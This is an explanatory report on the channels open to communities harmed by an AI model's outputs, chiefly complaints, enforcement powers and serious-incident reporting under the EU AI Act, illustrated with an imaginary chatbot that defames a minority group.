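# How communities harmed by an AI model's outputs can hold its developer to account

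## What it means to hold a developer to account for a model's outputs

Holding a developer to account means using a formal channel to make the company that built an AI model answer for what the model produces. An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce outputs such as text, images, scores or recommendations. Some outputs harm people, as when a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone or a screening tool marks down job applicants of a particular race. The people affected, or groups acting for them, can turn to several formal channels, which are established procedures for outsiders to request a review of a model already in use. Companies run some of these channels, regulators and courts run others, and non-profit groups keep public records of harm.

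When someone reports a harmful output, the developer may change the model, or it may only delete that output or pay one person while the model keeps producing the same thing for everyone else.

Suppose a social network's app includes a chatbot that runs on a language model licensed from another company. When users ask about a certain minority group, the chatbot repeatedly makes false and demeaning claims, such as that most members live off crime and that their charities are fronts for fraud. Sometimes it names a real community organiser and falsely claims she has a criminal conviction. Users post screenshots, which spread.

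*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Two entries come close to the imaginary case. The Russian company Yandex released a chatbot that gave racist and pro-violence replies, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch. The paper points out that in the Yandex case, the harm can reach members of a marginalised group who never used the chatbot.

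### Developer, deployer and platform

The developer is the company that builds a model or AI system and puts it on the market. EU law uses the word "provider". In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under its own name or trademark. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products; the models behind chatbots are the familiar example. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but its changes to Article 3, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, start at point 14. The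 definitions of provider and deployer are points 3 and 4.)

Article 3 does not define "platform". The word ordinarily means a service that hosts what its users post and shows it to other people.

In the imaginary case, the company that licenses out the language model is its developer. The social network is the deployer of the chatbot and the platform on which the screenshots circulate. Because the network offers the chatbot under its own name, the Act also makes it a provider of the chatbot, though not of the model inside. One company can easily hold all these positions.

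*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assigned roles, including that of deployer, in 9,001 incidents from three public databases. Under its rules, a platform whose own AI answers people in public is the deployer of that AI. The rules exclude pages that only republish what someone else made with AI. They also exclude a lone person who uses a model to harass somebody for private ends, which leaves some victims with no deployer to complain about.

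### Why a harmed person often cannot tell who caused the harm

Applying rules like these requires facts that outsiders seldom have. Even coders working from news coverage of an incident find it hard to identify the deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models independently label a sample of incidents, then measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on the provider's identity, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on the deployer's.

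The commercial links behind a product are mostly hidden from the public. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with models, data, chips, computing power and money. They acknowledge that the map is incomplete because public documents leave out private deals. The community organiser in the imaginary case may have no way of learning which company's model generated the false claim that she has a criminal record.

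The companies involved may not know much more than the person harmed. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), each firm in the chain tends to keep its knowledge of risks to itself, probably for commercial confidentiality, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example set in a hospital. A company updates its speech-to-text model, and the new version is better overall but worse at recognising certain medical terms when doctors with some accents say them. The errors enter patient records, and another company's model, which reads those records to warn of sepsis, starts to miss sick patients. The second company may not know that the first exists.

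When something goes wrong, this ignorance also lets the deployer blame a change in the model and the developer blame the way the deployer set it up. Hopkins and colleagues describe harmed people being passed from one support channel to another without result.

In the data of Richards and colleagues, the developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents, which gave people at least one obvious organisation to complain to. Neither was known in 9.4% of incidents, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people). Deepfakes are harder to trace on platforms where users can post them under a pseudonym and without naming their source. These figures cover only incidents that were reported in the news and then added to the database, so they don't describe AI harm in general.

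### Accountability as Bovens defines it

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament or an audit office, and sometimes a single person such as a journalist.

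Bovens's definition excludes much of what is called accountability, including merely publishing information that nobody in particular has to examine. Microsoft responded to the Tay affair with a blog post promising to learn and improve. A post like that does not meet the definition by itself, because it is addressed to the general public and no specific forum gets to question the company or judge its answer.

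Some scholars think a forum can hold someone to account through reporting and debate alone, without the power to punish. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and are still good at getting redress. The consequence can also come from another body, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. In AI too, a body with no powers of its own may still prompt another body to act.

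Bovens was writing about public authorities in the EU, and his scheme needs adjusting to fit a software company. A minister's duty to answer parliament comes with the office, whereas a developer's duty to answer a stranger has to come from a statute, a contract or public pressure, and sometimes none of these exists. It is also less clear who the forum is. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes, treat the people who contest an AI system as the forum. For formal channels, it seems better to reserve the word for the body that receives the report, because the organiser can demand an explanation but usually cannot compel one on her own.

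Bovens also discusses the problem of many hands, which is that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to a decision. His simplest remedy is to hold the organisation as a whole responsible and leave it to sort out its own staff. This works within one company but helps much less when several companies contributed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that the reuse of models has made it prohibitively difficult for a forum to find out by itself who is responsible for which component. One proposal, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, is to divide responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, while the regulated business that uses the system stays primarily responsible. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes the forum can get the facts.

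### Four steps and three measures

A report has to pass through four steps before it can affect a developer.

- Intake: someone files the report and the receiving body registers it.
- Review: the body gathers facts, and the company has to explain itself.
- Finding: the body decides whether the company broke a rule or caused the harm.
- Consequence: something happens to the output, the company or the model.

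The last three follow Bovens closely. Intake is an addition, because his account begins with an actor who informs the forum, and a regulator can't ask about a chatbot it has never heard of.

Channels can be compared on three measures. The first is access, meaning whether a harmed person can use the channel: who may file, what they must show at the start, what filing costs, and whether a group can file together. In the imaginary case, an important question is whether a channel is open only to the organiser, whom the chatbot named, or also to other members of the group, whom it insulted collectively.

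Speed is the time from the report to each later step: acknowledgement, review, finding, and change or payment. Each step needs its own time because an automatic acknowledgement may arrive in seconds and a decision a year later.

Enforcement power is what the receiving body can compel, which may be information, removal of an output, a change to the model, a fine or compensation. It doesn't depend on whether the body has ever used its powers, so a regulator with a large unused power scores highly.

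### Three results

If the organiser complains and somebody acts, the first possible result is that the output is removed. The platform may take down the screenshots, or the company may delete the conversation. This can help her a lot, but it does not stop the model from producing the same output in another conversation. A language model composes each answer using numerical settings it acquired in training, and deleting an answer does not change those settings.

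She may instead receive compensation. If the payment is large enough, the developer might also decide to fix the model, but the payment alone does not oblige it to.

Finally, the developer may change the model. Strictly, this means retraining or replacing it, but companies have cheaper options, such as adding a filter that blocks certain answers, giving the chatbot new standing instructions, or switching a feature off. These can reasonably be counted as changes to the model too, because they can protect people who never complained. They are weaker, though, because if the social network adds a filter to its own chatbot, every other business that licenses the same model still has the old behaviour. The most drastic measures are what the AI Act calls withdrawal and recall, which keep a system off the market or take it out of use.

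Hopkins and colleagues have a similar scheme with four parts: recourse stops the harm, repair restores the person's earlier position, reparation compensates, and prevention keeps the harm from occurring. Removal is a form of recourse, and payment is a form of reparation. A change to the model can stop a continuing harm and prevent later ones. They add that redress happens only if the parties agree to it or are compelled, and if it is technically and legally possible. The second condition is hard to meet for a change to the model. The social network can filter the chatbot or drop it, but it usually needs the developer to retrain the model, so a complaint that reaches only the deployer may never lead to retraining. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a large-scale analysis of what followed past AI incidents, found that efforts at reparation were unevenly distributed.

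### The channels open in the imaginary case

The organiser, or others in her group, might try any of these:

- the report button in the chatbot, or a feedback form on the developer's website;
- notice and action, the procedure by which a person flags content to a platform, which must then decide whether to remove it;
- a public incident database, whose editors may publish an entry;
- a complaint under the EU AI Act to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems;
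- a civil rights agency or equality body;
- a privacy regulator, since the chatbot made false statements about a named person;
- a court, with a claim under consumer, privacy or injury law.

The law requires developers to report serious incidents to an authority in some circumstances. People harmed by a model's outputs cannot start this process themselves. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

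Each body would judge the same sentence on different grounds. The platform would consider whether it breaks the platform's rules, the privacy regulator whether it contains inaccurate personal data, and the civil rights agency whether it is discriminatory. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. He considers courts the least ambiguous kind of forum because they apply detailed legal standards. He is more doubtful about interest groups and public panels, which often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

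### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts are the best source on enforcement powers but a poor source on how quickly enforcement happens, because a statute can set a deadline that no one meets.

Incident records show that a harm became public and sometimes what followed. They depend on journalists, and they over-represent large companies and the English-speaking world. Their counts can also depend on how long contributors search. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when nothing new turned up or time ran out. The date a database lists can differ from the date the harm began, and where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both, the median gap was 117 days. The records also contain little from the companies, which had themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents that the same team matched to their filings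 with the US securities regulator. A developer may therefore have fixed a model without leaving any public trace, so an entry with no recorded outcome is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Researchers can also test a reporting system by filing reports and timing the replies. This gives the most direct evidence of whether the company accepts reports and how quickly it replies, because the researchers measure both themselves. It reveals much less about what the company does with a report, since outsiders may not be able to tell whether a polite reply followed a real investigation.

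A docket, the official list of filings and rulings in a court case, gives exact dates and shows what a judge ordered. But allegations in a complaint are unproven, settlement terms are often confidential, and people who never found a lawyer don't appear in dockets at all.

Comparative case studies follow disputes from the first complaint to the outcome, sometimes over many years, and can suggest why one succeeded where a similar one failed. They cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because researchers choose cases with enough public material to study, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge they did. Complaints that a company ignored rarely leave such material.

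## What the EU AI Act lets an affected person demand

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator about an AI system, but it does not oblige the regulator to decide the complaint. Most of the Act's rules are duties that companies owe to regulators. The only right it gives an affected person against a company is the right to an explanation when a high-risk system (one used for a purpose that the Act regulates strictly, such as hiring or credit scoring) has contributed to a decision about them.

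The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of July 2026, amended the Act just before most of it took effect in August 2026. It postponed some duties, added a prohibition and gave more powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on model developers and some AI systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended text.

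### The right to complain

Under Article 85, anyone, including a company or association, may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act. The authority must take the complaint "into account" in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures.

This gives people generous access. The organiser does not have to show that the chatbot harmed her, or that she ever used it. Other members of her group can complain about the collective insults on the same terms, and a charity that the chatbot called a front for fraud could file in its own name.

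Once a person has filed a complaint, Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision or set a deadline for one. An authority could apparently read the complaint, treat it only as further evidence that chatbots need monitoring, and never reply. Individual authorities may promise more in their own procedures, and national administrative law may help someone an authority ignores altogether, but the Act guarantees neither.

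The Act does not entitle an affected person to compensation, and fines that the AI Office collects go into the EU budget. When regulators set a fine, they should consider how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered and what the company did to mitigate it, so a company under investigation has some reason to compensate people voluntarily. If it refuses, the person has to sue under other laws, which Article 85 does not affect.

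The Act gives the complainant no appeal either. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine from the AI Office, and can see the preliminary findings and much of the case file before the AI Office decides. The provisions on these proceedings give her no role.

The same Act treats some other complainants better. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the AI Office must reply within four months, give reasons if it declines to act, and report major developments if it goes ahead. Under Article 100, when the European Data Protection Supervisor considers fining an EU institution over an AI system it uses, it must involve any complainants "closely" in the proceedings. A person defamed by an EU agency's chatbot therefore has a stronger right to be involved in the case than someone defamed by a commercial chatbot.

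Authorities have good reason to choose which complaints they pursue. The AI Act borrows much of its enforcement from EU product law, under which inspectors look for dangerous goods and do not settle disputes between a buyer and a manufacturer. An authority that had to rule on every complaint might also have little time left for the worst systems. But this does not justify keeping the choice from the complainant, when the AI Office has to explain the same choice to a national authority.

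If the AI Office is in charge of the system, the organiser may therefore do better to persuade her national authority to send its own request, because that request starts the four-month period. The authority would need well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement.

Since 27 July 2026, the AI Act has been on the list of EU laws that approved organisations, including consumer organisations, can enforce in court on behalf of many consumers at once. But people whom a chatbot insults may not count as its consumers.

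### Which authority receives the complaint

The AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same company or corporate group built both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The usual case is a chatbot that a model developer offers under its own name. National authorities supervise the exceptions, which include systems that help run critical infrastructure and systems that police forces or banks provide.

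The AI Office also supervises AI in the online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as "very large" under the EU's Digital Services Act. These include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and Google Search, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Most other complaints go to national authorities.

In the imaginary case, the social network licenses its model from another company. The complaint goes to the AI Office if the Commission has designated the network as a very large platform, and to a national authority if the network is smaller. To work out where to send a complaint about a small network, the organiser would need to know who built the model, but she may not have that information.

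One incident can also involve two regulators. The AI Office has exclusive power over a system's deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. If a shop used the network's chatbot to answer customers, the AI Office would supervise the network and a national authority would supervise the shop.

Under the recitals to the EU's Omnibus, which explain the purpose of each change, assessment of an AI system inside a very large platform starts with the risk assessments and audits required by the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

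### Filing with the AI Office

The European Commission runs an online form called the AI Act Complaint Tool. A complaint goes through these steps:

1. The complainant checks that the problem concerns the AI Act and a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. The Commission tells people not to use the form for breaches of national law or of other EU laws.
2. She fills in the form with her identity, her contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. She can write in any official EU language and attach documents such as screenshots.
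3. The tool generates a reference number, which she uses in later correspondence.
4. The AI Office tells her if the complaint falls outside its remit. If she has consented, it may pass the complaint to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights.

The Commission's page on the tool sets no time limit for any of this and does not promise to tell her the outcome.

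The AI Office does not accept anonymous complaints through this form. The Commission says it needs a name and contact details to assess and handle complaints properly, and it promises confidentiality. But a company under investigation has a right to see the AI Office's file, except for confidential information. That exception may cover a complainant's name, although the Act does not say so explicitly. The organiser, whom strangers already take for a criminal, has reason to hesitate before filing. An association could file instead and keep its members' names out of the complaint.

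People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a provider that the AI Office supervises, can report anonymously to the European Commission through the AI Act Whistleblower Tool. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are. EU whistleblower protection also applies to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer at the social network could use the tool to report that managers ignored warnings about the chatbot, but the organiser could not.

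### Complaints about the model

The organiser may care more about the model than about the chatbot, because other businesses also license the model. Articles 53 to 55 set out the main duties of model developers. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities.

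The complaint tool excludes all of these duties. Article 89 gives downstream providers, which are companies that build an AI system around a model, the right to complain about breaches of them. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), such a company must email a signed form explaining why it qualifies and what the developer did wrong. In the imaginary case, the downstream provider with this right is the social network that the organiser is complaining about.

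The network has little reason to file a complaint for her, since it relies on the developer to keep its chatbot running. PPC Land points out that the network would have to complain under its own name, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the developer can get access to the file to defend itself. An employee of the developer could report the same breach anonymously through the whistleblower tool.

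Opening this channel to everyone would be of limited help to an affected person, because none of these duties directly forbids false or demeaning output. The duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest, since the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. But that duty covers only the most capable models, and false claims about one minority might not qualify as a systemic risk. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

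If the threshold were met, the Commission could request under Article 93 that the developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers are the Act's most direct route to changing the model itself, and their use would affect every business that licenses it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can investigate and enforce the rules on models from 2 August 2026. A scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict, can alert the AI Office to such a risk, and a national authority can ask the Commission to act. An affected person can write to the panel or the authority, but has no formal right to a response.

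### Which rule the chatbot breaks

A complaint has to allege an infringement of the Act, and the chatbot's claims about the minority group probably do not infringe it.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time.

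The duties would ordinarily not cover the organiser's case in 2027 either, because a chatbot for casual conversation is not on the list of high-risk uses. A chatbot with many purposes may be an exception. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes draft Commission guidelines under which such a system can count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its documentation, marketing and contracts. A general ban on such uses in the terms of service would not be enough.

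The classification matters because providers of high-risk systems must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Omnibus allows providers of other systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for the same purpose under strict conditions, but it does not require them to look for bias. The social network can therefore choose whether to test its chatbot for prejudice against the organiser's group.

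The Act's transparency duties already apply. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that they cover systems that talk to users or generate content, whether or not those systems are high-risk. A chatbot must let people know that they are dealing with AI. If the network had left out this notice, a complaint could get it added, but the chatbot could still call a whole community criminal.

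The remaining option is Article 5, which prohibits, among other practices, the use of purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, including harm to a group. A lawyer might argue that the chatbot's false claims lead users to stop giving to the group's charities. But the word "purposefully" makes this case hard to win if the model just gets its facts wrong.

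National authorities can also evaluate a system because it threatens fundamental rights, and they must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. But under Article 79 they evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it complies but is still dangerous, they can demand changes under Article 82 only if it is high-risk. Neither article seems to cover a chatbot that does harm without breaking a specific rule. For the organiser, the most useful result of a complaint to the AI Office could be a referral to an equality body or another authority that applies different law.

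### Explanations of decisions

The AI Act offers people more when an AI system helps to make a decision about them. Suppose an employer rejects another member of the group after an AI tool gives her application a low score. Article 86 entitles her to have the employer explain clearly what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. For this right to apply, the decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

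Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for hiring tools start on 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer can argue that the Act does not yet recognise any hiring system as high-risk, and that argument looks sound.

Some applicants may have to wait longer, because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date until their design changes significantly. The recitals apply this exemption to the whole type and model, so a single copy sold before December 2027 can exempt later copies of the same tool. An employer that keeps using an unchanged tool might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

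Even a full explanation does not reverse the decision or change the tool. It also comes from the deployer, who may know little about how the developer's system works. The explanation is probably most useful as evidence for a discrimination claim.

### The ban on intimate images made without consent

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The best-known targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The Omnibus added the ban while several regulators were investigating sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to Euronews (2026), EU law before the ban treated nudification mainly as a content issue and a violation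 of privacy and transparency.

Suppose the social network's chatbot can also edit photographs, and users get it to undress the organiser in one. She can now cite the ban, which covers systems built for this purpose and also general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A single fake image might not prove that, but evidence that many users had obtained similar images would make her case much stronger.

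The safeguards must also correct misuse that people report. If the organiser had flagged the first image to the network and nothing had changed, she could present the network's inaction as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate.

The safeguards suggested in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its outputs. A provider that has to add them must change its system, and perhaps the model as well. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

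No equivalent rule covers demeaning text, and one would be harder to write. Deciding whether a sentence about a minority is false, or demeaning enough to prohibit, raises much harder questions about freedom of expression than the fairly narrow question of whether an image realistically shows an identifiable person naked without consent. The recitals justify even the ban on images as a closely tailored restriction of that freedom.

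### What a complaint can set off

Under Article 75a, the AI Office can begin using its powers over the company in response to a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. It can request information informally, in which case the company may decline to answer but must not mislead, or it can order the company to answer. It can inspect premises, with a court's permission where national law requires it, and demand access to the AI system and explanations of it. It can also order the company to preserve data and documents. The AI Office could use these powers to establish whose model produced the claim about the organiser.

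Under Article 75b, the company can then offer commitments. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. This might be the quickest way to get the system changed, because the company proposes a fix it knows it can deliver. The Act does not require anyone to ask the complainant whether the fix is adequate. However, the AI Office may reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, so she can still watch for failures, and new screenshots of the old behaviour would be useful evidence.

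The AI Office can decide under Article 75c that a company has broken the Act and order it to comply within a reasonable period. The Office can also withdraw or recall a system. Its power to impose penalties generally expires five years after the infringement ends.

| Breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, including the ban on intimate images | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
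| Most other duties on AI systems, including transparency | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | €15 million or 3% |
| Defying certain AI Office orders or binding commitments | 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company, but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies when the fine concerns an AI system. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, rather than the widely reported €35 million. An order to leave the market is a more serious threat to such a site. The daily penalty in the last row is based on PPC Land's reading of the Act, but the Act's own wording is less clear.

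National authorities have similar powers, with a stricter timetable once they find a violation. If an authority finds under Article 79 that a risky system breaks the rules, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict the system or remove it from the national market. The Act sets no time limit for reaching the finding, so a complaint could wait a year before the 15-day deadline applies.

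The correction must cover every affected system the company has made available in the EU. In this respect the Act is better suited to changing systems than to helping individuals. But an order can only enforce the Act's own requirements, and in the imaginary case it would bind the social network, not the model's developer.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Member states were supposed to choose their authorities by August 2025, but in April 2026 the Commission's web page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact point for complaints and other enquiries for only eight of the 27. Three of those eight appointments were still awaiting final adoption.

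Some countries have probably named a contact point since then, and a country can have an authority without appearing on the list. Where no contact point exists, people have no address to write to. They may also lose the one procedure with a four-month deadline, because a national authority has to send its request to the AI Office through the contact point.

Under the recitals to the Omnibus, the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise to work within reasonable timeframes, but the recitals contain no staffing figure. The Commission has until August 2028 to evaluate whether the AI Office has the powers it needs and whether it needs more resources.

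NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the ban on intimate images took effect. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which did the analysis for Green members of the European Parliament, found that the sites had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million from the EU. Only one site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. One afternoon is too short to judge a regulator, although the sites' operators could have known the date since July.

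The Commission also formally asked Apple, Google and Meta for information on how they prevent nudification tools from spreading. Apple and Google run app stores and Meta runs social networks, so the requests seem to be more about how these tools are distributed than about the models inside them. Kitson notes that national authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. They would normally be responsible for acting against a small site that runs on another company's model. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier.

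NewsIreland.EU's account does not link the Commission's requests to a complaint from the public. The Commission's page on the complaint tool does not give the number of complaints or their results. It is also early, because even a national authority that sent the AI Office a request on 2 August could have waited until 2 December for a first answer.

The effect of complaints may be hard to see. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the names of the parties, but it does not have to disclose whether a complaint prompted the case. If it never opens proceedings, it has no decision to publish. Member states must report their fines and any related litigation to the Commission every year, but they do not have to report how many complaints they received or what they did with them.

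## What developers must report after a serious incident

Some laws require a developer to tell a public authority when its AI has caused serious harm. The developer owes this duty to the authority, so it gives the injured person no legal claim, including for compensation. She cannot file the report herself and may never learn that one exists. If the developer fails to report an incident as the EU AI Act requires, she can complain under Article 85, but the authority need not act on her complaint.

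A report can still help her, because the company that knows most about the system must give the facts to a body that can order changes to it.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
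- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not require a breach of fundamental rights to be serious. Read literally, it would cover an AI tool's rejection of a single job applicant because of her ethnicity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a breach as reportable only if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. But the phrase "large scale" does not appear in the Act's definition, and guidance can't amend the Act, so a court might prefer the literal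 reading.

The draft is broader on indirect harm. A malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it. It still counts when an employer interviews only the candidates an AI tool lets through, or when a doctor relies on a faulty analysis of a scan, which answers the common excuse that a human made the final decision. However, the draft excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors. Harm to health includes serious psychological illness, which matters for chatbots.

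### How Article 73 works

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. A report goes through these steps:

1. A deployer that discovers a serious incident informs the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties.
2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the AI Office alone supervises the system, the report goes there instead.
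3. The provider investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The authority takes "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. It also notifies the Commission, even if it has decided to do nothing.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm.

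| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A hiring tool that discriminates in the same way in three countries might qualify, which would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. This is uncertain because the draft guidance's examples of collective interests are the environment, public health and democratic institutions, not protection from discrimination.

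The time limits run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. An injured person has no formal role in the process, but if she sends the provider a dated letter with evidence, the company will find it harder to claim later that it did not know. The provider may file an incomplete report and complete it later, so an unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for missing the deadline.

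The duty to take corrective action is the most important part of Article 73 for anyone who wants the system changed. The provider can still fix a fault quickly, but it must first inform the authorities if the change could hinder a later inquiry into the causes. Under the draft guidance, such changes could include overwriting training data or modifying log files.

If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, Article 77 lets these bodies obtain documentation about a high-risk system through the authority. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke the law, the bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. An equality body could therefore get evidence that a rejected applicant could not obtain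 alone. But confidentiality rules cover the material, and nobody has to share it with the applicant.

Some industries already report incidents under other EU laws. For medical devices, and for listed high-risk uses where the provider already has equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A company that the AI Office supervises risks a fine if it fails to report.

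### Why Article 73 has no practical effect yet

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article came into force. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and under the Omnibus, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a provider can argue, like an employer under Article 86, that it has no high-risk system. The amended Act does not state this consequence, but it is hard to read the dates any other way. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in the same chapter and is also postponed.

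The exemption for older systems also seems to cover incident reports, so an unchanged hiring tool might discriminate for years without triggering Article 73.

The Commission's guidance is also late. Article 73 required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and consulted on it until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have adopted one, and the postponement of the high-risk rules has made it less urgent. Several lists of examples in the draft end in empty brackets, so the "large scale" test could still change.

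### The duty on the most capable models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have a separate duty to report. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. This duty does not depend on a high-risk use, so it can cover an ordinary chatbot if the underlying model is advanced enough.

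The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office's voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply. The code's chairs state in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules.

The code sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. They have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Until an incident is resolved, the developer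 must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

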